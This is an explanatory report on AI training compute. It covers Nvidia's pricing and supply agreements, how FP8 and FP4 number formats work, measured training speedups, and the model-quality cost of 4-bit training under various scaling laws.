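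Long contracts delay price changes for customers. Those with existing orders benefited in late 2026, when Nvidia charged them the old prices despite its higher costs. In a slump, similar agreements would keep customers paying more than the market price. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so if spending flattened in 2028, years of purchases would still remain.

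Nvidia also guarantees some of its smaller cloud customers a minimum income on part of their capacity, in return for a share of their rental revenue above that level. By October 2026, these agreements were worth $32 billion. They make these companies less likely to have to rent out chips at any price they can get, and they give Nvidia a reason to want high rents. In a deep slump, though, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity that nobody wanted.

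If those supports failed, bankrupt companies might sell their chips cheaply. Kress expects about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers that rely on Nvidia's financial support, which would be roughly $185 billion of hardware. She considers the risk limited because other customers could use the same chips, but if spending were flat, those customers would probably want a large discount.

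Such a sale would raise compute per dollar only briefly. A developer that spends a fifth of its yearly budget on used systems at half price gets 1.2 times as much hardware that year. The next year, with no used systems left to buy, it gets the usual amount. It keeps the extra chips until they wear out or become too expensive to run. Very low rents would also be temporary, because a cloud company may accept them for chips it already owns but won't buy replacements unless it expects to recover their full cost.

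A lasting gain would require Nvidia or its competitors to keep selling new hardware at a lower markup. A long plateau in spending makes that more likely, but none of the earlier slumps held Nvidia's margin down for much more than a year. A reasonable guess is that the margin would fall to about 60% over several years, a smaller drop than the one to 50% that Bernstein considered. Each data center dollar would then buy 1.2x to 1.3x as much compute, depending on Nvidia's share of the cost. That gain equals seven to ten months of growth at 1.37x a year.

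## How much faster do chips run in FP8 and FP4?

Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's peak speed, but training speeds up by much less. In tests on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 8-bit training ran about 1.3 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit training ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as 16-bit. Many developers were already training in 8 bits by late 2026. For them, moving to 4 bits gives a gain of about 1.2 to 1.4x, equal to 7 to 13 months of growth at 1.37x a year.

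### How a number fits into 4 bits

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent, which sets how large the number is, and the remaining bits give a fraction, which sets how finely the format separates nearby values. Except for numbers very close to zero,

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a constant subtracted from the stored exponent to allow negative exponents. In FP4 it is 1, so the bits 0 10 1 mean a positive sign, a stored exponent of 2 and a fraction of one half, which gives 1.5 × 2^(2 − 1), or 3.

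| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives.

To multiply two numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their fractions, including the leading 1. In BF16 that means multiplying two 8-digit binary numbers, which takes 64 one-digit products. The FP8 format E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4, so multipliers can be much smaller and more of them fit on a chip. Peak speed usually only doubles each time the number of bits is halved, because the chip also needs circuits to deliver the numbers and add up the products, and Nvidia's chips do that addition in higher precision.

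Lower-precision numbers also take less memory. A billion numbers need 2 GB in BF16, 1 GB in FP8 and a little over 0.5 GB in FP4. This matters because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data center GPUs doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years.

### One scale for each block

The numbers in a neural network vary far more than FP4's range of 0.5 to 6 allows, so training software divides them by a scale before rounding, and the chip multiplies the scale back in afterwards. If millions of numbers shared a single scale, one very large number would make most of the others round to zero, so both common FP4 formats give each small block of numbers its own scale.

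*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes how MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which has to be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, and each block's scale is an FP8 number, which can also take values between powers of two. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, the array that contains the blocks.

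Ignoring the tensor's scale, a block whose largest number is 9 needs a scale of 1.5 to turn that 9 into 6, FP4's largest value. NVFP4 can store 1.5 exactly, but the closest scales MXFP4 can store are 1 and 2. With a scale of 2, no number in the block is too large for FP4.

| Original number | NVFP4: stored value × 1.5 | MXFP4: stored value × 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 → 9 | 4 → 8 |
| 5.2 | 3 → 4.5 | 3 → 6 |
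| −2.4 | −1.5 → −2.25 | −1 → −2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 1 |

MXFP4 never uses the value 6 in this block, so it has fewer steps. A scale of 1 would give finer steps but reduce the 9 to a 6. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) found in early tests that rounding the scale up worked better than rounding it down, both for a model's intermediate results and for its gradients, which determine how to adjust the weights.

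Storing the 8-bit scales adds half a bit per number in NVFP4 and a quarter of a bit in MXFP4, for totals of 4.5 and 4.25 bits.

### Peak speeds by chip

The table gives each chip's peak dense rate, in trillions of operations per second. Dense rates exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The figures for Rubin, the GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, are preliminary specifications.

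| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 relative to FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | Not supported | – |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | Not supported | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2x |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3x |
| Nvidia Rubin (training) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 2x |

Like the GB300 with its extra 4-bit speed, Rubin is an exception to the usual doubling. Its peak speed more than quadruples from 16 to 8 bits. A developer who moved from the GB300 to Rubin would get 1.6 times the peak speed when training in BF16, compared with 3.5 times in FP8.

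An H100 or TPUv7 can still store numbers in 4 bits to save memory, but it has to convert them to a larger format before multiplying, so the arithmetic gets no faster.

### Why training speeds up less than arithmetic

Smaller formats mainly speed up the large matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic in training but not all of the time. Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe leaves several other steps in 16 or 32 bits, including attention (in which the model compares tokens with each other), normalization (which keeps the numbers in a steady range) and the final output layer. The optimizer, which updates the weights, works in 32 bits. When several chips split a layer, they exchange partial results in 16 bits.

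Let f be the share of the original running time that the smaller format affects, and k the factor by which that part speeds up. If the original run takes one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f and the rest takes f/k, so

speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

If peak throughput doubles (k = 2) and this affects 70% of the running time (f = 0.7), the new running time is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of the original, a speedup of 1.54x. The last column of the table shows the limit, where the affected part takes no time.

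| Share of time affected (f) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.60x | 1.71x | 2.0x |
| 0.7 | 1.54x | 2.11x | 2.40x | 3.3x |
| 0.9 | 1.82x | 3.08x | 4.00x | 10x |

The three values of k are the peak speedups over BF16 for FP8, FP4 on a B200, and FP4 on a GB300. At f = 0.5, the GB300 shortens training by only about 7% compared with the B200, even though its FP4 arithmetic is 50% faster.

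Some linear layers also have to stay in higher precision, because training fails if all of them use FP4. In a 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. If those layers take a proportional share of the time, f falls from 0.7 to about 0.59, and the gain from making arithmetic four times faster falls from 2.1x to 1.8x. Nvidia's tests suggested it could have kept fewer layers in BF16.

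Another safeguard, the Hadamard transform, also takes time. It mixes neighboring numbers before rounding so that one large value doesn't dominate its block. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that dropping the transform and moving the last 16 BF16 layers to FP4 raised the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model on a GB200 by 21%, from 3,212 to 3,894 tokens per second. The test covered only the model's calculations on one chip, so the gain for a full training run would be smaller.

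Converting numbers to FP4 also takes time, which the formula leaves out. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) timed each step of FP4 training for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a gaming card whose FP4 peak is eight times its BF16 peak. The multiplications took 22% of the time and the conversions another 13%. Attention, normalization, the output layer and other steps unaffected by FP4 took the remaining 65%.

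Training on the card was 1.85 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. The linear layers alone ran 3.4 times as fast, with conversion included. Together, these figures imply that the linear layers took about 65% of the BF16 run. If they had reached the full factor of eight, training would have been 2.3 times as fast. Larger models should gain more, because matrix multiplications take up a larger share of their training time.

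### How much of Nvidia's 3.2x comes from FP4?

The largest published gains come from changing the chip as well as the format. Nvidia reports that GB200 systems using FP4 trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips (the H100's generation) using FP8. Nvidia chose the comparison, but the times come from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to reach a set level of accuracy, so they already include any extra training that FP4 needed.

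According to the same post, the GB200 was up to 1.4 times as fast in FP4 as it had been in FP8 in the previous round of the benchmark. Dividing the total gain of 3.2x by 1.4 leaves roughly 2.3x for the change of chip, close to the 2.5x difference between the two chips' peak FP8 speeds. On a log scale, the change of format accounts for roughly 29% of the total gain.

Even that share is probably too high, because Nvidia also improved its software between the two rounds. Such improvements can be large. In June 2026, Nvidia reported that software changes had made training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 1.27 times as fast in three months, although some of those changes moved more of the work to 8-bit precision. If better software contributed 1.1x to the GB200's 1.4x, the switch to FP4 contributed only 1.27x.

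The speedup from the newer chip also depends on the model. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) compared the B200 with the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, on a small, 1.3-billion-parameter language model. With both chips using mixed precision, the B200 was 1.55 times as fast, although its peak 16-bit speed is 2.3 times as high.

Nvidia also calculates that the GB200 delivers almost twice as much training per dollar of rent as the H100, but MLPerf's organizers have not verified this figure. It implies that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to rent as an H100. FP4 and the newer software increased training per dollar by a factor of about 1.4, and the chip itself increased it by another factor of 1.4, after accounting for its higher rental price. The chip's contribution is ordinary hardware progress, which the long-run trend already includes.

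Nvidia reports that the GB300 runs 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 did in its earlier FP8 result. The GB200 itself gained 1.4x in FP4, which leaves about 1.36x for the newer chip, less than the 1.5x difference in peak FP4 speed. Not all of the 1.36x comes from faster FP4 arithmetic, since Nvidia attributes the GB300's lead in the June 2026 results mainly to its larger memory and power budget.

### Tests on the same chip

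A fairer test changes only the number format. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* comes close. On a B200, training was 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4. Both results fit the formula with f at about 0.5. The match is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run kept four groups of layers in BF16 and processed twice as many training examples at a time, which was possible because NVFP4 takes less memory. The chip reached about half its peak speed in BF16 but only a fifth of its peak speed in FP4.

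Panferov and colleagues got similar results with their own NVFP4 method on a server with eight B200s. Training was 1.48 times as fast as in BF16 for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 1.68 times as fast for an 11-billion-parameter model. Frontier models are far larger, so their linear layers could gain more, but they also train on thousands of chips, and the time those chips spend exchanging data could reduce the overall speedup.

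Better software can recover some of the time lost to conversion. In ordinary FP4 training, the chip often writes 16-bit results to memory, reads them back to find the scales, writes the 4-bit numbers, and reads those for the next multiplication. Hu combined these steps, so the operation that produces the numbers also converts them. On a GB200, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at 18,800 tokens per second per chip in BF16. Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software raised that to 27,600, or 1.47 times as fast. The combined method reached 32,500 with NVFP4 and 37,900 with MXFP4.

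MXFP4 was faster partly because the chip can set each scale after reading just 32 numbers. With NVFP4, it has to find the largest number in the whole tensor before it can finish converting any block, so a group of threads on one part of the chip may have to wait for all the other groups. Hu also tried giving each part of the tensor its own outer scale, which removed most of the waiting and raised NVFP4 to 33,200 tokens per second.

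The fastest MXFP4 version had a noticeably higher training error. Adding a Hadamard transform reduced the error and lowered the speed by less than 2%, to 37,200 tokens per second, or 1.98 times the BF16 speed. But the BF16 run handled half as many examples at a time, repeated more calculations to save memory, and used more conventional software. Optimizing the BF16 version equally well would probably reduce the speedup but not eliminate it.

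The remaining tests compare FP4 with FP8, the more relevant starting point for most large developers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (Cim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that MXFP4 raised speed by 20% on AMD's MI355X. The model needed 8 to 9% more training data to reach the same result, so the net gain was about 10%.

*NVIDIA's NVFP4 Boosts JAX Model Training on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, 2026), a news article, repeats a much higher figure from Nvidia, which claims that training is up to 73% faster than in FP8. For that speedup, the multiplications moved to FP4 would have to take 84% of the FP8 run's time on a chip that is twice as fast in FP4, or 63% on a GB300, which is three times as fast. That is possible for a favorable model, but the claim is a poor guide to the typical gain.

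| Source | Chip | Formats compared | Peak gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B200 | FP8 and BF16 | 2x | 1.33x |
| NVIDIA | B200 | NVFP4 and BF16 | 4x | 1.59x |
| Panferov and colleagues | B200 | NVFP4 and BF16 | 4x | 1.48–1.68x |
| Hu | GB200 | Standard NVFP4 and BF16 | 4x | 1.47x |
| Hu | GB200 | Optimized MXFP4 and BF16 | 4x | 1.98x |
| NVIDIA | GB200 | NVFP4 and earlier FP8 | 2x | Up to 1.4x |
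| Cim and colleagues | MI355X | MXFP4 and FP8 | 2x | 1.20x |

Nvidia's B200 results also imply a gain of 1.2x from FP8 to FP4 (1.59 / 1.33), the same as on AMD's chip. The 1.4x gain for Llama 3.1 405B is higher, as the formula predicts for a much larger model. With f at 0.7, the speedup over BF16 is 1.54x for FP8 and 2.11x for FP4, so going from FP8 to FP4 gives 1.37x.

### Which formats do developers already use?

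DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used FP8 in 2024 for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described 8-bit training as widely adopted. A developer that already trains in FP8 has already had the one-time gain of about 1.3x to 1.5x over BF16.

FP4 training has moved from research into use, but the public evidence comes mainly from Nvidia. The company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the longest publicly documented 4-bit run at the time. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's earlier work only simulated NVFP4 by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them in BF16, so it tested accuracy but saved no time. For the Nemotron 3 family of open models, Nvidia extended NVFP4 training to up to 25 trillion tokens and used real 4-bit multiplications.

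Benchmark entries have moved to 4-bit formats more quickly. In late 2025, NVIDIA could still claim that its platform was the only one with FP4 results in MLPerf Training. By the June 2026 round, 64 of 227 results used a 4-bit format, according to a count by the investor newsletter What The Chip Happened. Most entrants sell chips or rent them out, and they compete on how fast they can train models that nobody will use. Developers have more reason to be careful when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

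OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the formats they train in, so it is uncertain which ones they use. Google and Anthropic do much of their training on TPUs, and better software can't give them the FP4 gain on the TPUv7. They would have to replace those chips. Developers with Blackwell chips already have the hardware for FP4 and could switch to it within one model generation.

| Current format | New format | Likely gain in training speed | Growth at 1.37x a year |
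|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP8 | 1.3–1.5x | 0.8–1.3 years |
| BF16 | FP4 | 1.5–2x | 1.3–2.2 years |
| FP8 | FP4 | 1.2–1.4x | 0.6–1.1 years |

These gains apply to the whole data center, unlike a cut in chip prices, because a chip that trains 1.3 times as fast gets 1.3 times as much work out of everything around it. On the GB300, moving from FP8 to FP4 could make training nearly 1.6 times as fast for a model with f = 0.7.

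The gain could also grow as developers move more of the work into smaller formats. For the June 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA ran the multiplications in attention and the output layer in 8 bits instead of 16. Each change like this raises f. Once the linear layers are fast, raising f adds more speed than raising the chip's peak speed does.

Going below 4 bits would add little speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chips can keep getting faster by using fewer bits per number. A 2-bit format could represent at most four values. Even if a model could learn with so few, doubling the arithmetic speed again would make training only 11% faster at f = 0.5.

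## How much model quality does training in FP4 cost?

In the better experiments, a model trained in FP4 ends with a loss about 0.8 to 1.5% higher than the same model trained in 8 or 16 bits. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It falls very slowly as compute grows, so closing even this small gap with extra training can use up most of the speed that FP4 adds. Returning to a larger format near the end of training takes less compute than that extra training. After allowing for quality, moving from FP8 to FP4 gives a gain of about 1.1 to 1.3x, equal to four to ten months of growth at 1.37x a year.

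### How rounding harms training

Training does three matrix multiplications in every linear layer. One produces the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and one produces the gradient for the layer's weights. FP4 training rounds the inputs to all three.

Outliers cause some of the loss in quality, even though each block of numbers has its own scale. If the largest number in a block is 12, every number smaller than 0.5 rounds to zero.

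Rounding can also bias the gradients. If a thousand gradient values each equal 0.1 in FP4's units, rounding to the nearest FP4 value makes them all zero, so their total is 0 instead of 100. More training doesn't average this error away, because it always has the same sign.

Weight updates are usually far too small for FP4. The closest FP4 values to 1 are 0.5 and 1.5, so a weight stored as 1 would round back to 1 after any update smaller than 0.25. Training software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, adds the updates to it, and rounds a copy to FP4 for each multiplication.

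The master copy doesn't solve the problem completely, because the rounded copy can flip back and forth between two values. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a single weight whose best value is 0.25 but whose rounded copy has to be a whole number. The loss is the squared distance from 0.25, so it would be lowest, at 1/16, if the rounded copy stayed at 0. Training instead makes the rounded copy repeat the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average loss of 3/16. Training for longer with smaller steps doesn't stop the cycle.

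### Remedies

Stochastic rounding removes most of the bias. The software rounds each number up or down at random, with

probability of rounding up = (number − lower value) / (upper value − lower value)

With stochastic rounding, a gradient of 0.1, which lies between 0 and 0.5, rounds up a fifth of the time. Of a thousand such gradients, about 200 become 0.5, so the total stays close to the true value of 100. The error on each individual number is larger on average than with rounding to the nearest value. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia found that stochastic rounding was essential for gradients in its 12-billion-parameter model, but that using it for weights or intermediate results made a smaller model's training diverge.

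A Hadamard transform deals with outliers by replacing a group of numbers with sums and differences of the whole group. For four numbers, it adds them with different patterns of plus and minus signs and halves each result, which turns 8, 1, −1, 0 into 4, 3, 5, 4. The software transforms both inputs to a multiplication so that the transforms cancel, which changes the rounding error but not the exact product.

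The transform can also make that error worse. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Nvidia found that it helped in the multiplication that computes weight gradients but reduced quality in the other two. The effect also depends on the number format. In Hu's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, adding a transform cut the excess loss from MXFP4 training from 6.53% to 2.11%, but raised the excess loss from one version of NVFP4 training from 2.24% to 2.88%.

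Cim and colleagues found that their model needed 26 to 27% more training data with MXFP4 in all three multiplications and no remedy than with FP8. A fixed Hadamard transform cut the extra data to 8 to 9%. Training failed to converge with stochastic rounding or with a transform that used random signs, although Nvidia relies on both. The two groups used different chips, formats and software, so a developer can't assume that a recipe from one system will work on another.

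Some layers need more than four bits whatever the rounding method. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes, but its 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used FP4. Keeping the last 15% of layers in BF16 prevented this. Nvidia also found that the last layers were the sensitive ones. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* reports an exception, an 8-billion-parameter model that trained stably with all 112 eligible layers in FP4, using block scales with a wider range. Its final loss was 0.8% higher than that of a run with the same scales and Nvidia's standard settings.

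Developers can also switch to a larger format late in training, when they lower the learning rate (the size of each update). In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, switching from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens lowered the loss to that of an FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass, which produces the layers' outputs, cut the gap in loss with the FP8 run from 1.5% to 0.5% and required BF16 for about 6% of the run's arithmetic. Switching at the very end narrowed the gap less, presumably because the learning rate was too low by then for the weights to adjust.

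In Kim and colleagues' tests on a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass also raised the loss more than using it only in the backward pass (0.94 to 1.22%, compared with 0.32 to 0.72%).

### How large is the gap in practice?

In the longest detailed comparison, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in FP4. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of training, then rose to just over 1.5% above it as the learning rate fell. Agrusa and colleagues reported smaller gaps, measured against BF16, in runs a tenth as long. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss of their 8-billion-parameter model was less than 1.2% above the BF16 run's. The gap was less than 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Their recipe reduced the gap by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points on the two models compared with Nvidia's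 recipe, several times the variation between repeated runs.

*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimizer and reports a similar gap for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Formats compared | Final loss above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 and FP8 | Just over 1.5% |
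| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | About 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 and BF16 | About 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 and BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | Ten FP4 recipes and BF16 | 0.87–6.53% |
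| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | FP4 and BF16 | 0.84% |

The shorter runs deserve less weight. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. Hu's runs stopped at 160 billion tokens and never lowered the learning rate, so they didn't include the phase in which the gap widened in Nvidia's runs and in those of Agrusa and colleagues.

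Benchmark scores show less damage than the loss does. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter FP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version. It averaged slightly higher in mathematics and about three points lower in coding, though Nvidia suspects the coding gap was noise. These scores suggest that FP4 didn't cause a large failure, but they are too noisy to detect the drop in quality that would come from, say, 20% less training.

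Training in FP4 may weaken a model's recall of facts more than its loss suggests. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Models trained in NVFP4 had to see a fact 1.52 times as often as BF16 models to recall it equally well, although their loss was only 2% higher. Part of this gap came from rounding during the test, since the ratio fell to 1.30 when both models answered in BF16.

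Lu and Zhang trace much of the effect to noise in the gradients. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Noise raises that estimate, so each example changes the weights less. Noise also obscures part of what the model could learn from the example. A higher learning rate didn't fix the problem. The problem barely shows up in average loss, because common words and frequently repeated facts dominate the average. The main experiments used models of about 40 million parameters and simulated FP4 in software, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain.

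### What is a loss gap worth in compute?

A simple scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training grows, can convert the gap. Suppose, as an illustration, that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A model whose loss is higher by a fraction e then needs

extra compute factor = (1 + e)^(1/0.05) = (1 + e)^20

to catch up. An excess of 0.87% costs 1.19x in compute, and an excess of 2.69% costs 1.7x, most of a doubling. The table applies this to five of Hu's recipes, in which "fused" means his faster software.

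| Recipe | Speed relative to BF16 | Training loss relative to BF16 | Compute needed to catch up | Gain left | Validation loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44x | +0.87% | 1.19x | 1.21x | +0.30% |
| Standard NVFP4 | 1.47x | +1.34% | 1.31x | 1.12x | +0.42% |
| Fused NVFP4 | 1.73x | +2.69% | 1.70x | 1.02x | +1.31% |
| Fused MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98x | +2.11% | 1.52x | 1.30x | −0.30% |
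| Fused MXFP4 without transform | 2.01x | +6.53% | 3.5x | 0.57x | +6.70% |

The fastest recipe is the worst choice, because its speed doesn't make up for its lower quality. For the other recipes, the result depends heavily on whether we convert the training loss or the validation loss. The training figures come from a single batch at the end of each run, while the validation figures come from a fixed set of other text. On the validation text, MXFP4 with the transform did slightly better than BF16, but Hu ran each recipe only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

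The amount of compute needed to lower loss is also uncertain. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates an early scaling law in which doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5%. With the amount of data fixed, compute grows in proportion to parameters, so loss scales with compute to the power of about −0.074. On that estimate, closing the loss gaps from FP4 training takes less compute.

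Later scaling laws usually include a minimum loss that no amount of training can get below. Hu's BF16 model ended with a loss of 2.36. If, for illustration, 1.7 of that were irreducible and the rest fell as compute to the power −0.15, an excess of 0.87% of the total loss would be 3% of the part that training can still reduce.

In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test, the model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of about one percentage point with the model trained in NVFP4.

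| Exchange rate | Cost of a 0.87% gap | Cost of a 1.5% gap | Cost of a 2.69% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling parameters cuts loss by 5% | 1.12x | 1.22x | 1.43x |
| Loss falls as compute^−0.05 | 1.19x | 1.35x | 1.70x |
| Floor of 1.7, rest falls as compute^−0.15 | 1.22x | 1.41x | 1.84x |
| Extra tokens in Nvidia's test | 1.31x | 1.60x | 2.30x |

The last row has the highest value partly because Nvidia added only data. A developer with more compute would normally also enlarge the model, which lowers the loss more efficiently than adding data alone.

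By these four exchange rates, a 1% gap cancels out a compute gain of between 1.14x and 1.37x. Moving from FP8 to FP4 makes training only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, so a developer who accepted the gap could gain almost nothing. The late switch is a better option. At the speeds Nvidia measured on the B200, doing the last 18% of training in BF16 would reduce the gain over FP8 from 1.2x to 1.08x. Doing it in FP8, which Nvidia suggests might also work, would leave 1.16x. For a larger model that gains 1.37x from moving to FP4, the remaining gain would be 1.14x with BF16 and 1.28x with FP8.

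These estimates are consistent with the net gain of about 10% that Cim and colleagues measured on AMD's chip. By these estimates, the gain from moving to FP4 is modest compared with the gain from the earlier step from BF16 to FP8.

### Where do the gains from fewer bits end?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models in formats from 3 to 16 bits to find out how precision trades off against size. They found that a model trained in low precision behaves like a smaller model trained in high precision. If the weights, the intermediate results and attention all use P bits and are equally sensitive to rounding, their law becomes

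effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where N is the actual number of parameters and γ is a constant fitted to the experiments. At high precision, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and extra bits are wasted. At low precision, it falls quickly.

If training cost is proportional to the number of bits, halving P pays for a model with twice as many parameters. This helps only if enough of them remain effective. Under the law, the best value of P is about 1.9 times γ. For a developer who starts at four times that value, the first halving gives 1.87 times as many effective parameters for the same money. The second reaches the best value and gives 1.32 times as many as the first. A third halving leaves 0.75 times as many as the second, and a fourth leaves 0.47 times as many as the third. The compute budget doesn't appear in this calculation, so the best precision is the same for small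 and large runs. Kumar and colleagues concluded that both 16-bit training and the race to go below 4 bits may be suboptimal.

Better methods have since lowered the best number of bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with weights and intermediate results of only 1 bit, but finds that about 4 bits gives the best result for a given cost, slightly better than 3 and clearly better than anything higher. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits floating-point formats poorly, and that the split between exponent and fraction bits matters as well as the total number of bits. It also finds that at low precision, training a model on too much data eventually makes it worse.

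Kim and colleagues make the most serious objection to FP4 at large scale. In the earlier laws, a developer can always make up for rounding with a larger model or more data. Their formula includes an error that neither removes, such as the one from the weight that keeps flipping between two values. It predicted the loss of larger held-out models more accurately than an earlier law without this error. It also implies that the best precision rises with the compute budget. If NVFP4 multiplies three times as fast as BF16 and an 8-bit format 1.8 times as fast, 8 bits becomes the better choice in the forward pass at around 10^20 FLOP, and in both passes at around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest known training run used 10,000 times the larger of these amounts.

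As training compute grows, a fixed loss gap takes proportionally more compute to offset, because less reducible loss remains. In the illustration with a loss floor of 1.7, offsetting a 0.87% gap takes 1.22x the compute. After 100 times more training compute, the reducible part of the loss would be half as large, and offsetting the same absolute gap would take about 1.5x the compute.

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that, in models with 10 to 324 million parameters, the gap to BF16 narrows as compute grows, but some of it remains. Its largest FP4 model, a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters, also shows a measurable gap. This result and Kim and colleagues' can both be right. If the gap shrank by a quarter while the reducible loss halved, the compute needed to close the gap would still rise from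 1.22x to 1.35x. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 0.9 billion parameters and their largest run used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so their prediction for frontier training is a very long extrapolation. It is a reason to doubt the FP4 gain, but not yet to dismiss it.

Under any of these laws, there is little left to gain from going below four bits. Going from 16 bits to 1 takes only four halvings, and FP8 and FP4 have already used two. The next halving would cut memory by less than half, because the block scales don't shrink with the numbers. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number including its scales, and a 2-bit version with the same scales would take 2.5, a 1.8x reduction.

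Chips would also need circuits for the smaller format. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, supports a 6-bit format but runs it no faster than 8-bit numbers. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies how to train models with 1-bit weights, but such weights mainly make a finished model cheaper to store and run. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights doesn't speed up training, because the chip still multiplies them in the higher precision of the other input.

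### Frontier models and reinforcement learning

Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly 1/700 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for longer runs, but no public comparison comes close to frontier scale. Agrusa and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for larger production runs.

Measuring the quality gap directly would mean training a frontier model twice, once in FP4 and once at higher precision. Small tests are cheaper but can miss late failures, such as the divergence after 300 billion tokens. If the loss starts drifting, the developer can switch to higher precision earlier than planned, which reduces the risk but gives up part of the speedup.

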